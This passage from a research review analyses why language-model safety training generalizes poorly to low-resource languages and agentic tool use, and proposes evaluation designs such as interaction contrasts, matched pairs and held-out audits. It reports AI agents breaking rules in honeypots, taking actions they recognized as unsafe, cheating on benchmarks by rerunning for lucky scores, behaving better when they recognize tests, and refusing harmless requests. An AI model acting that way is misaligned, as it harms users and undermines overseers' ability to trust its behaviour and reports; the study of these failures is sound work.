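Dada et al. (2023) explain that realist reviewers select documents less for the quality of their methods than for what they add to an understanding of causes. A study conducted entirely in English could therefore help to explain failures in Igbo. Qi and colleagues' finding that training mainly affects an answer's opening words is a good candidate for such an explanation, but the language review excluded all purely English work. The RAMESES Project gives its highest grade for searching to reviewers who look outside the programme for places where the same mechanism may operate.

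Both reviews contain evidence that can test a theory. If pretraining coverage were the main limit on safety in a language, a model that learned more of that language should become safer in it. But Upadhayay and Behzadan, whom Lemofouet and colleagues cite, found that teaching an aligned model a new language could make it less safe, even with harmless data. This does not refute the explanation, because later training may disrupt behavior the model learned earlier in ways that pretraining does not. A realist reviewer would look for studies that separate the effect of knowing more of a language from the effect of further training.

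Li and colleagues propose that benchmarks disagree because they differ in features such as the source of danger, the realism of the setting and the scoring method. AgentDojo and InjecAgent match on four of the six features in the proposed scheme, so they should give fairly similar results, but they gave opposite results for three of the strongest models. Either the scores are wrong or the theory leaves out something important.

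### Five candidate configurations

The configurations below combine evidence from the reviews and from individual studies. A high confidence grade would require that several independent teams had changed the proposed mechanism and seen behaviour change as predicted in different contexts. Moderate means at least one experiment has produced similar evidence, but a serious rival explanation remains. Low means researchers have inferred the mechanism mainly from the outcome.

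| Name | Context | Mechanism | Outcome | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak signal | Safety data is mostly in high-resource languages | A harmful request in another language produces a signal of harm too weak to trigger refusal | The model answers the request | Moderate for small open models |
| Fallback | Safety data consists of chat without tools | When it works as an agent, the model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect of an AI | The model misbehaves as an agent | Low to moderate |
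| Separate learning | Training covers written refusals but not tool calls | The model learns to refuse in words separately from learning to hold back a call | The model refuses in writing but makes the forbidden call | Low |
| Narrow lesson | Training examples closely resemble a test | The model learns to respond to the pattern they share | The model passes the test but misbehaves elsewhere | Low |
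| Shared reasons | The model has learned reasons for good behaviour | The model treats later examples as cases of those reasons | Good behaviour carries over to new contexts | Moderate |

### A signal too weak for refusal

The best evidence for this configuration is for the link between the signal and refusal, because Aziz and colleagues restored many refusals in low-resource languages by raising harmfulness scores. The outcome is also well documented in their models and, with a weaker method, in Faruna's tests of West African languages.

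Much less is known about the context. Companies rarely disclose which languages their safety data covers. Krasnodębska and colleagues varied the languages in refusal training, but they did not measure harmfulness scores afterwards. Their experiment therefore shows that the training data can affect refusal, but not that it does so by strengthening the signal.

A shortage of pretraining text could explain the same failures, even if safety data plays no special role. Lucas and colleagues report that harmful output rises from 1% in English to 35% in languages such as Hausa, Igbo and Javanese, while instruction-following falls by 20 percentage points. A model that understands a language poorly might lose both the ability to avoid harmful output and the ability to follow instructions. Poor understanding would also fit the rise in false refusals that Aziz and colleagues observed, which a weak signal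 of harm cannot explain.

Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of 61 model settings failed most often in English, which is the hardest result to reconcile with the configuration. The configuration therefore applies, at most, to models that refuse reliably in English. To test it on those models, researchers could train copies of one model on equal amounts of safety data but vary the share in Swahili. If more Swahili data increased refusals without raising the harmfulness score, the proposed mechanism would be wrong. If it changed neither, a lack of safety data would probably not be the cause. Confidence is low for large commercial models because outsiders usually cannot measure their internal signals.

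### Agents that fall back on pretraining

The context is unusually well established here because Kutasov and colleagues knew that nearly all the harmlessness training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tool calls. The outcome is also clear from the honeypots.

The evidence that the models fell back on pretraining is less direct. Stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, but this does not show where the misbehaviour came from.

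The evidence that fits this configuration least well comes from the same study. Training Sonnet 4 on advice to users reduced its misbehaviour to about 1%, although that data was also chat without tools. Chat-only data is therefore not enough to produce the failure, and the configuration's context must also include what the chats taught. A better version would be that an agent falls back on pretraining when its safety data contains neither examples of tool use nor principles that apply to it.

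Agents might instead break rules because training has rewarded them for completing tasks, regardless of the text about AIs in their pretraining data. On ODCV-Bench, the 12 models in Li and colleagues' comparison misbehaved in 12% to 67% of cases.

Researchers could separate these explanations by pretraining two models on the same text, except that stories of AIs behaving badly would be removed from one model's copy. Both models would then receive the same chat training and the same training on tasks. If they misbehaved equally often when acting as agents, those stories would not be the source of the problem. This experiment would be expensive, but researchers could try it with small models first.

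### Refusal in words and restraint in action

This configuration mostly redescribes the data. Cartagena and Teixeira showed that a model can refuse in writing after attempting a forbidden call. Calling the two behaviours "separately learned" doesn't explain that result unless someone also shows how training separated them.

The context is plausible, since refusal training usually consists of written requests and replies. But developers may also have trained recent commercial models on tool calls, so outsiders cannot assume this context applies to every model that fails in this way.

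Two results count against a clean separation between what models write and what they do with tools. When models made harmful tool calls in Nawal and colleagues' tests, they usually failed to refuse in writing too. And of the 11 models that Li and colleagues could test on AgentHarm, ten had a harm score of 0.20 or lower, on a scale from 0 to 1. Models can therefore show restraint in tool calls, though these scores do not show whether they learned it from written refusals or from training on tools.

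A simpler explanation is that a model with a single tendency to refuse might recognize the harm only after making the call. But this cannot explain every case. Li and colleagues note that in several benchmarks, agents recognized that an action was unsafe and took it anyway.

Researchers could directly test whether models learn written refusal separately from declining harmful tool calls by training one copy of a model on each. If the copy trained on written refusals avoided forbidden calls as reliably as the other, the claim of separate learning would be wrong. Researchers could also strengthen the internal signal for written refusal just before the model chooses a call. If this prevented forbidden calls without stopping legitimate ones, the two kinds of refusal would share at least part of a mechanism.

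### Narrow lessons from test-like examples

Kutasov and colleagues chose training cases that resembled the honeypots, so the context is known. Evidence for the outcome comes from their experiment, in which the model improved on the honeypots but not on a separate audit, and from a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of this evidence comes from one company.

The mechanism is much weaker because saying that the model learned "a narrow response" only restates that it improved on one test and not on another. Kutasov and colleagues identified a pattern in the training cases, a threatened goal and an unethical way to protect it. Researchers could test the idea by removing one of these elements at a time. If the trained model behaved just as well without the full pattern, it would have learned something broader than this configuration claims.

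Evaluation awareness could produce the same results. A model trained on artificial dilemmas may learn to recognize tests and be more careful in them, rather than learn a response to a particular kind of dilemma. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by weakening the model's internal representation of being tested. If misbehaviour then returned on the honeypots, test recognition would be part of the explanation.

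Chen, Wen and Kirchner's AI agents improved behaviour beyond the tests whose scores they optimized, which contradicts any general claim that training aimed at tests teaches only narrow lessons. But the agents worked on several tests at once, so the configuration might still hold if its context were limited to examples that share one structure. This is a post hoc suggestion, and testing it would require varying the number of structures while keeping the amount of training data constant.

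### Reasons that carry over

The proposed mechanism in this configuration is that a model interprets later examples using the reasons it has learned. Without it, the claim that training on reasons improves behaviour in many contexts would have no mechanism, because training on reasons is an activity. The RAMESES Project lists confusing a programme's activities with its mechanisms as a common error.

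The cheese experiment is the most direct evidence for this, because two copies of a model learned different values from identical examples after training on different explanations of them. The same method also greatly reduced misbehaviour by agents.

In related work, Jagadeesh and colleagues found that rewarding character traits such as truthfulness improved behaviour well beyond the training conversations. This supports the broader idea that some training carries over between contexts, but they did not teach the model reasons for those traits, so the mechanism may be different.

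Better writing could also explain the results of Anthropic's experiments on ethical advice. If equally polished answers without reasons worked just as well in new contexts, the reasons would not be what mattered. This objection applies less to the cheese experiment, since better writing alone would not make one copy of the model prefer cheaper goods and the other prefer American culture.

Baines and colleagues found that their model largely stopped following its charter when just 2% of its later training examples favoured profit. We therefore need to narrow the context: the reasons carry over when later training does not favour a conflicting motive. The more favourable experiments did not test this condition.

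### A common explanation

For its highest grade, The RAMESES Project asks reviewers to explain the pattern across several configurations. Gaps in the training data could explain many failures in low-resource languages and with tools, but alignment training has also worked in contexts its data did not cover. Refusal training in English greatly reduced harmful answers in Slovenian, and advice given in chat made a model behave better as an agent.

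A better theory would explain which new contexts a model treats like the ones it was trained on. For languages, the explanation may be similar internal representations, since training against toxic text carried over best to languages that mGPT represented much as it did English. For agents, training might carry over from giving advice to acting when the same reason applies equally to both. Nobody has yet shown that these are the same mechanism. If they are, researchers should be able to predict how far training in one context will improve behaviour in another by measuring how similarly the model represents the two before training.

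## Designing evaluations that explain failures

To test such a prediction, researchers need to compare the trained model with a copy that did not receive the training, in both contexts. The trained model's failure rate in Swahili is not enough, because it combines the effect of training with how the model would have behaved in Swahili without it.

### Crossing training with context

Suppose developers train one copy of a model to refuse harmful requests and give a second copy the same amount of harmless training. They then send both copies the same harmful requests in English chat, in Swahili chat and in English with tools. The table gives invented rates at which each copy complies.

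| Context | Without refusal training | With refusal training | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| English chat | 70% | 10% | −60 points |
| Swahili chat | 70% | 30% | −40 points |
| English with tools | 90% | 30% | −60 points |

The trained copy fails 30% of the time both in Swahili and with tools, so a test of that copy alone would make the two problems look the same. Researchers can tell them apart with an interaction contrast, also known as a difference in differences:

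contrast = (trained − untrained in the new context) − (trained − untrained in the familiar context)

For Swahili, the contrast is −40 − (−60) = 20 points, so training prevented fewer failures than in English chat, and developers would need to find out why it carried over poorly. For tool use, the contrast is −60 − (−60) = 0. Training helped as much as in English chat, but the model started from a higher failure rate, so developers might need more of the same training or a safeguard in the surrounding software.

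Whether training worked less well with tools than in English chat depends on the scale used to measure the reduction in failures. Training removed 86% of the failures in English chat but only 67% of those with tools, so a researcher who compared proportions would conclude that it worked less well with tools. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) used this kind of contrast to test whether safety training makes models less useful in some languages than in others. A judge model compared each safety-trained model's answers to harmless but dangerous-sounding requests with those of an unaligned counterpart. The "safety cost" is how often the judge preferred the unaligned answer. It was higher in most other languages than in English, though Qwen3 showed the opposite pattern.

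As a check, the researchers trained two copies of a small Qwen3 model on the same 60,000 examples. One copy then received 20,000 English safety examples, and the other received 20,000 ordinary examples in several languages. The safety cost was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in four other languages. If the safety training had no effect outside English, that average should have been about 50%, so something else probably influenced the judge. The two sets of 20,000 examples also differed in language and source, so a cleaner control would have used harmless English examples written in the same style as the safety data.

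Simple before-and-after comparisons of a model's internal activity mix the effect of alignment with the effect of formatting, because aligned models receive text in a chat format that base models never saw in training (Nakamura, 2026, *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*). In that paper, a difference-in-differences comparison recovered a direction much closer to the known refusal direction, with a similarity of 0.50 to 0.86, compared with 0.18 to 0.39 for the simple comparison.

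A small experiment by Nawal and colleagues bears on whether models learn to refuse in writing separately from learning to hold back harmful tool calls. They trained models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers, none involving tools, then tested tool calls on 296 other harmful requests. In three models, the training carried over to tool calls without spoiling the harmless behaviour that the researchers tested, but it did not carry over cleanly in every model. So models do not always learn the two separately. Each result comes from a single training run, so the differences between models may partly be chance.

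Crossing training with context doubles the number of runs, and only someone who can train the model can do it.

### Matched pairs

Evaluators can use matched pairs, giving a model the same request in two contexts. This ensures that neither context has harder requests, and it usually makes the estimated difference between contexts more precise.

Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests in chat and 870 with tools. If these were two separate sets of requests, the drop would be 3 points with a 95% margin of error of 2.8 points. If they were the same requests, researchers could count those whose outcome changed. With 50 refused only in chat (b) and 20 refused only with tools (c), the margin would be

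1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = 1.6 points

The margin shrinks because the other 930 requests had the same outcome in both contexts. McNemar's test gives 30² / 70 = 12.9, far above the usual threshold of 3.84. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing differences question by question.

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma et al., 2026) tested 11 models on harmful requests that combined text and images, with and without tools such as zooming. The rate of failing to refuse was higher with tools for all 11 models, by 5.7 points on average. To check whether the instructions were responsible, the researchers tested five commercial models with and without tools under two prompt styles. Tools raised the failure rate by 3.8 points with a minimal prompt and 4.2 with a structured one, a difference of only 0.4 points. Replacing the zoom tool with a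 fake one that returned the original image changed the failure rate by no more than 0.2 points, which suggests that what the tool returned mattered little.

Takehi and colleagues propose that tool results bury the original request. Repeating the request just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6%, as this explanation predicts. But seeing the request again might also make a model more careful without tools. Repeating the request both with and without tools would show whether it helps more with tools.

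Researchers can also add the parts of a context one at a time. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), framing malicious tasks as agent work barely changed how often two small models refused them. Refusals fell when the models received tools, and fell further when the test called for an action. Each step adds another run per request, but comparing only chat with an agent could not show where the drop began.

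Pairing becomes harder when failure has two stages. Writing a request in Igbo may make a model more likely to open a web page and also more likely to give a harmful answer afterwards. If researchers looked at all the pages it opened in each language, they would be comparing different sets of requests. For the second stage, Nawal and colleagues therefore compared only requests for which the model had opened the page in both languages, so the result applies only to those requests.

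### Controls and mechanism measures

Matched pairs show that a context changed the outcome, but several explanations may remain. Each addition below helps to separate two of them.

| Addition | What it separates | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless version of each request, in every context | Better judgement from refusing everything | Twice as many runs |
| A score for completing the harmless version | Restraint from inability | Tasks with a checkable result |
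| Several answers to each request | Unreliable refusal from consistent failure on certain requests | Runs multiply by the number of answers |
| Separate scores for text and tool calls | Refusing in words from refraining from action | Rules for each tool, written in advance |
| A measure of the proposed mechanism | Missing the harm from detecting it and complying | Usually access to the model's internal activity |

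Researchers need to score text and tool calls for the same exchange, as the GAP benchmark does.

The right number of answers to collect per request depends on how erratic the model is. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* uses ten, based on a simulation in which a single trait produced the results. The main pattern in the simulated data accounted for 24% of the variation with one answer per request and 73% with ten.

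However, ten answers to one request are worth less than single answers to ten requests, because they tend to agree. If the correlation between answers to the same request is ρ, then n answers with m per request are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten answers to each of 100 requests and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 answers are worth only 182. Ignoring this makes results look more certain than they are. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Cartagena and Teixeira checked for the problem by keeping one randomly chosen run out of every three, and 13 of their 16 significant differences between system prompts remained significant.

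Researchers should decide how to measure the mechanism before they see the outcomes, including which layer they will read and what score counts as detecting harm. Someone who can choose among 40 layers afterwards will probably find one that fits the explanation. Researchers should also change the mechanism to test whether it explains the failures. Gupta and colleagues found that the internal signal behind refusals in chat was weaker when four of their five models chose an action, and that a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. But in four of the five models, restoring the signal prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls, mostly by removing the call altogether, so something besides the weak signal must have contributed.

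### Predicting a context left out of the analysis

A good explanation should also predict results in a context that wasn't used to form it. To test this, researchers can leave one context out, fit the explanation to the others, write down a prediction for the omitted context, and compare it with the result. They then repeat this for each context.

Suppose refusal training reduces harmful compliance by 60 points in English, 50 in Italian and 40 in Swahili. The languages score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 on a measure of similarity to English taken before training. Extending a straight line through these results gives a predicted effect of 30 points for Igbo, which scores 0.4, while averaging the three known effects gives 50. An observed effect of 32 points would support the idea that the effect depends on similarity to English, and 48 would count against it.

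How good a prediction method looks depends on the baseline it is compared with. When Zhang and colleagues left out a language, their item response model easily beat predictions based on each language's failure rate. But those predictions were only guesses, because they had no data on the omitted language. Each model setting's overall failure rate was a fairer baseline, and it came closer to matching the item response model.

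If researchers have already tested several contexts, they can leave one out without any extra runs. With only three or four contexts, though, many wrong explanations will fit the results.

### Held-out audits: Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic's study of automated alignment researchers shows how to organize a held-out evaluation. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describe teams of AI agents that proposed and tested 1,601 training methods for ten faults. The researchers gave each test a different role:

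| Test | Role |
|---|---|
| Three to five safety benchmarks per fault | The agents tried to improve these scores |
| Three benchmarks of general ability | The researchers rejected methods that caused a significant drop |
| One held-out safety benchmark per fault | The researchers used it to choose among the leading methods |
| Petri, an automated audit with conversations of up to five turns | Final test, which nobody used to choose a method |

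The operating system blocked the agents from accessing the held-out data. The agents also had to describe each method in writing before they saw its result, so they could not invent a rationale afterwards.

For each safety benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed:

share closed = (new score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

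Anthropic (2026) used a geometric mean to combine the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, so the result is zero if any share is zero. An agent therefore could not succeed by improving one benchmark and neglecting the rest. The share closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking.

The gains carried over to the held-out benchmark for all ten faults and to almost every Petri comparison, but further optimization did not always make the model safer. On Petri's deception scale, where 10 is worst, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method scored 5.4 and the top-ranked method scored 5.7.

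Optimizing several benchmarks at once seems to have been important. When Chen and colleagues gave agents only one benchmark for prompt injection (instructions planted in material the model reads), the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others. In a similar experiment on harmful requests, the researchers rejected methods that refused too many harmless requests. The rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap on one benchmark, compared with 28.6% for accepted methods, so they would have won if the researchers hadn't checked for excessive refusals.

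The check on general ability was much weaker and ruled out a collapse but not a substantial loss. With 200 to 300 questions per benchmark, the researchers generally rejected a method only if a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following got worse for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

A held-out test can closely resemble the tests it is meant to check. For power-seeking, the held-out test used other games from the benchmark that the agents were already optimizing. For prompt injection, it moved from text tasks to an agent with tools, which is a harder test of generalization. In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and Petri was no longer an independent test because the agents were optimizing it. This training closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model.

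None of these tests shows why a method worked. To explain that, a developer would have to combine a held-out audit with a measure of the mechanism.

### What the designs cost

Each combination of conditions is a cell, and the number of cells grows quickly as conditions are added. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models on 54 requests, with three system prompts, two wordings and three levels of monitoring, and ran each combination three times. That made 6 × 54 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 17,496 runs, which cost about $120, or 0.7 cents each.

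To estimate a failure rate p to within three percentage points, researchers need about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.03²

independent trials. This is about 1,070 if the rate is 50% and 385 if it is 10%. A design with two versions of a model, five languages, tools on or off, three system prompts, and harmful and harmless requests has 120 cells. At 1,070 trials each, it needs 128,400 runs. These would cost about $880 at 0.7 cents each, but $256,800 if each run were a long agent task costing $2.

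An interaction contrast needs more trials because it combines four uncertain rates. If each rate has a margin of three points and the samples are independent, the contrast has a margin of √(4 × 3²) = 6 points. Reducing the contrast's margin to three points takes four times as many trials, or about 4,280 per cell. Pairing usually lowers this number.

Ruling out rare failures takes many trials. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit of p ≈ 3/n. A model with no failures in 300 trials could still fail 1% of the time, and researchers would need 3,000 trials without a failure to lower the limit to 0.1%.

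Partial designs save money by leaving out cells that are irrelevant to the theory. To test whether Swahili safety data strengthens the signal for refusal, researchers could compare two training mixes on harmful and harmless requests in English and Swahili, which requires eight cells instead of 120.

With training, language and tools each set to one of two levels, an evaluation should cover all eight combinations. Engineers often run only a balanced half of them, but those four cannot distinguish the effect of language from the interaction between training and tools. This is acceptable when interactions are small, but here researchers want to measure them.

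Theory can also help researchers identify contexts that a routine test would miss. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), versions of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code in an educational setting showed almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. But on some questions, misalignment rose when the prompt resembled a classroom, like the training data. Researchers who tested only common contexts would have passed these models.

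### The case for simple averages

Evaluations designed to explain failures are often unnecessary. A company deciding whether to offer a model in Swahili needs to know how often the model fails on Swahili requests, whatever the cause. A buyer comparing 20 models needs a figure calculated the same way for each, which an interaction contrast built around one developer's training data will not provide. Evaluators can meet both needs by publishing results for each of a fixed set of contexts, along with their average.

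Limited access is harder to overcome. Outsiders who cannot examine a commercial model's internal activity or obtain a copy without its alignment training can still use matched pairs, harmless versions and left-out contexts, but their claims about mechanisms will be weaker. Developers could run the other tests themselves and publish the results, though readers would then have to trust the developers' choices.

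More comparisons also produce more false findings. If researchers make 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real differences exist, they have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one "significant" result. Automated researchers make this worse because they can try so many methods. Chen and colleagues confirmed 39 attempts at cheating, 26 of which involved rerunning the same model in the hope of a lucky score.

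Jamal and colleagues limited this risk in their school trial by planning to test only a few hypotheses, drawn from theory and interviews. Researchers can also require stronger evidence from each comparison. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, but with 20 comparisons it nearly doubles the number of trials needed to detect a given difference. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies less severe corrections to every comparison a researcher runs. Researchers will usually learn more from two or three comparisons chosen in advance than from 20 chosen afterwards.

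### A one-page reporting template

The entries below continue the invented Swahili example.

| What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Context-mechanism-outcome configuration | In Swahili (context), a harmful request produces too weak a signal to trigger refusal (mechanism), so the model answers it (outcome) |
| Rival explanation | The model cannot detect harm in Swahili; harmful and harmless requests would then have similar harmfulness scores |
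| Training conditions | 20,000 English refusal examples, or 20,000 harmless English examples in the same style; one training run each |
| Contexts, and why | English and Swahili chat; no tools, because the claim does not concern them |
| Requests and answers | 1,070 harmful requests, each with a harmless version; native speakers checked the translations; one answer each, plus ten answers to 100 requests to check stability |
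| Mechanism measure | Harmfulness score at layer 20; the team fixed the layer and threshold before grading any answers |
| Harmful compliance in every cell | English: 70% untrained, 10% trained; Swahili: 70% untrained, 30% trained |
| Interaction contrast | 20 points (95% interval: 15 to 25) |
| Controls on the trained copy | False refusals: 2% in English, 3% in Swahili; misunderstood requests: 1% and 4% |
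| Text and tool calls | Text only; the results say nothing about tool calls |
| Test of the mechanism | Raising the score in Swahili cut harmful compliance from 30% to 14%; false refusals rose from 3% to 4% |
| Left-out context | Igbo: predicted training effect 30 points, observed 32; the average of the other contexts predicted 50 |
| Held-out audit | Another team ran it once, after the developers had chosen the training method; harmful compliance in Swahili was 33% |
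| Number of comparisons | Two planned, with a Bonferroni correction; six others, marked exploratory |
| Cost and access | 8,560 main runs, plus stability checks and tests in Igbo; full access to one open model with 8 billion parameters |
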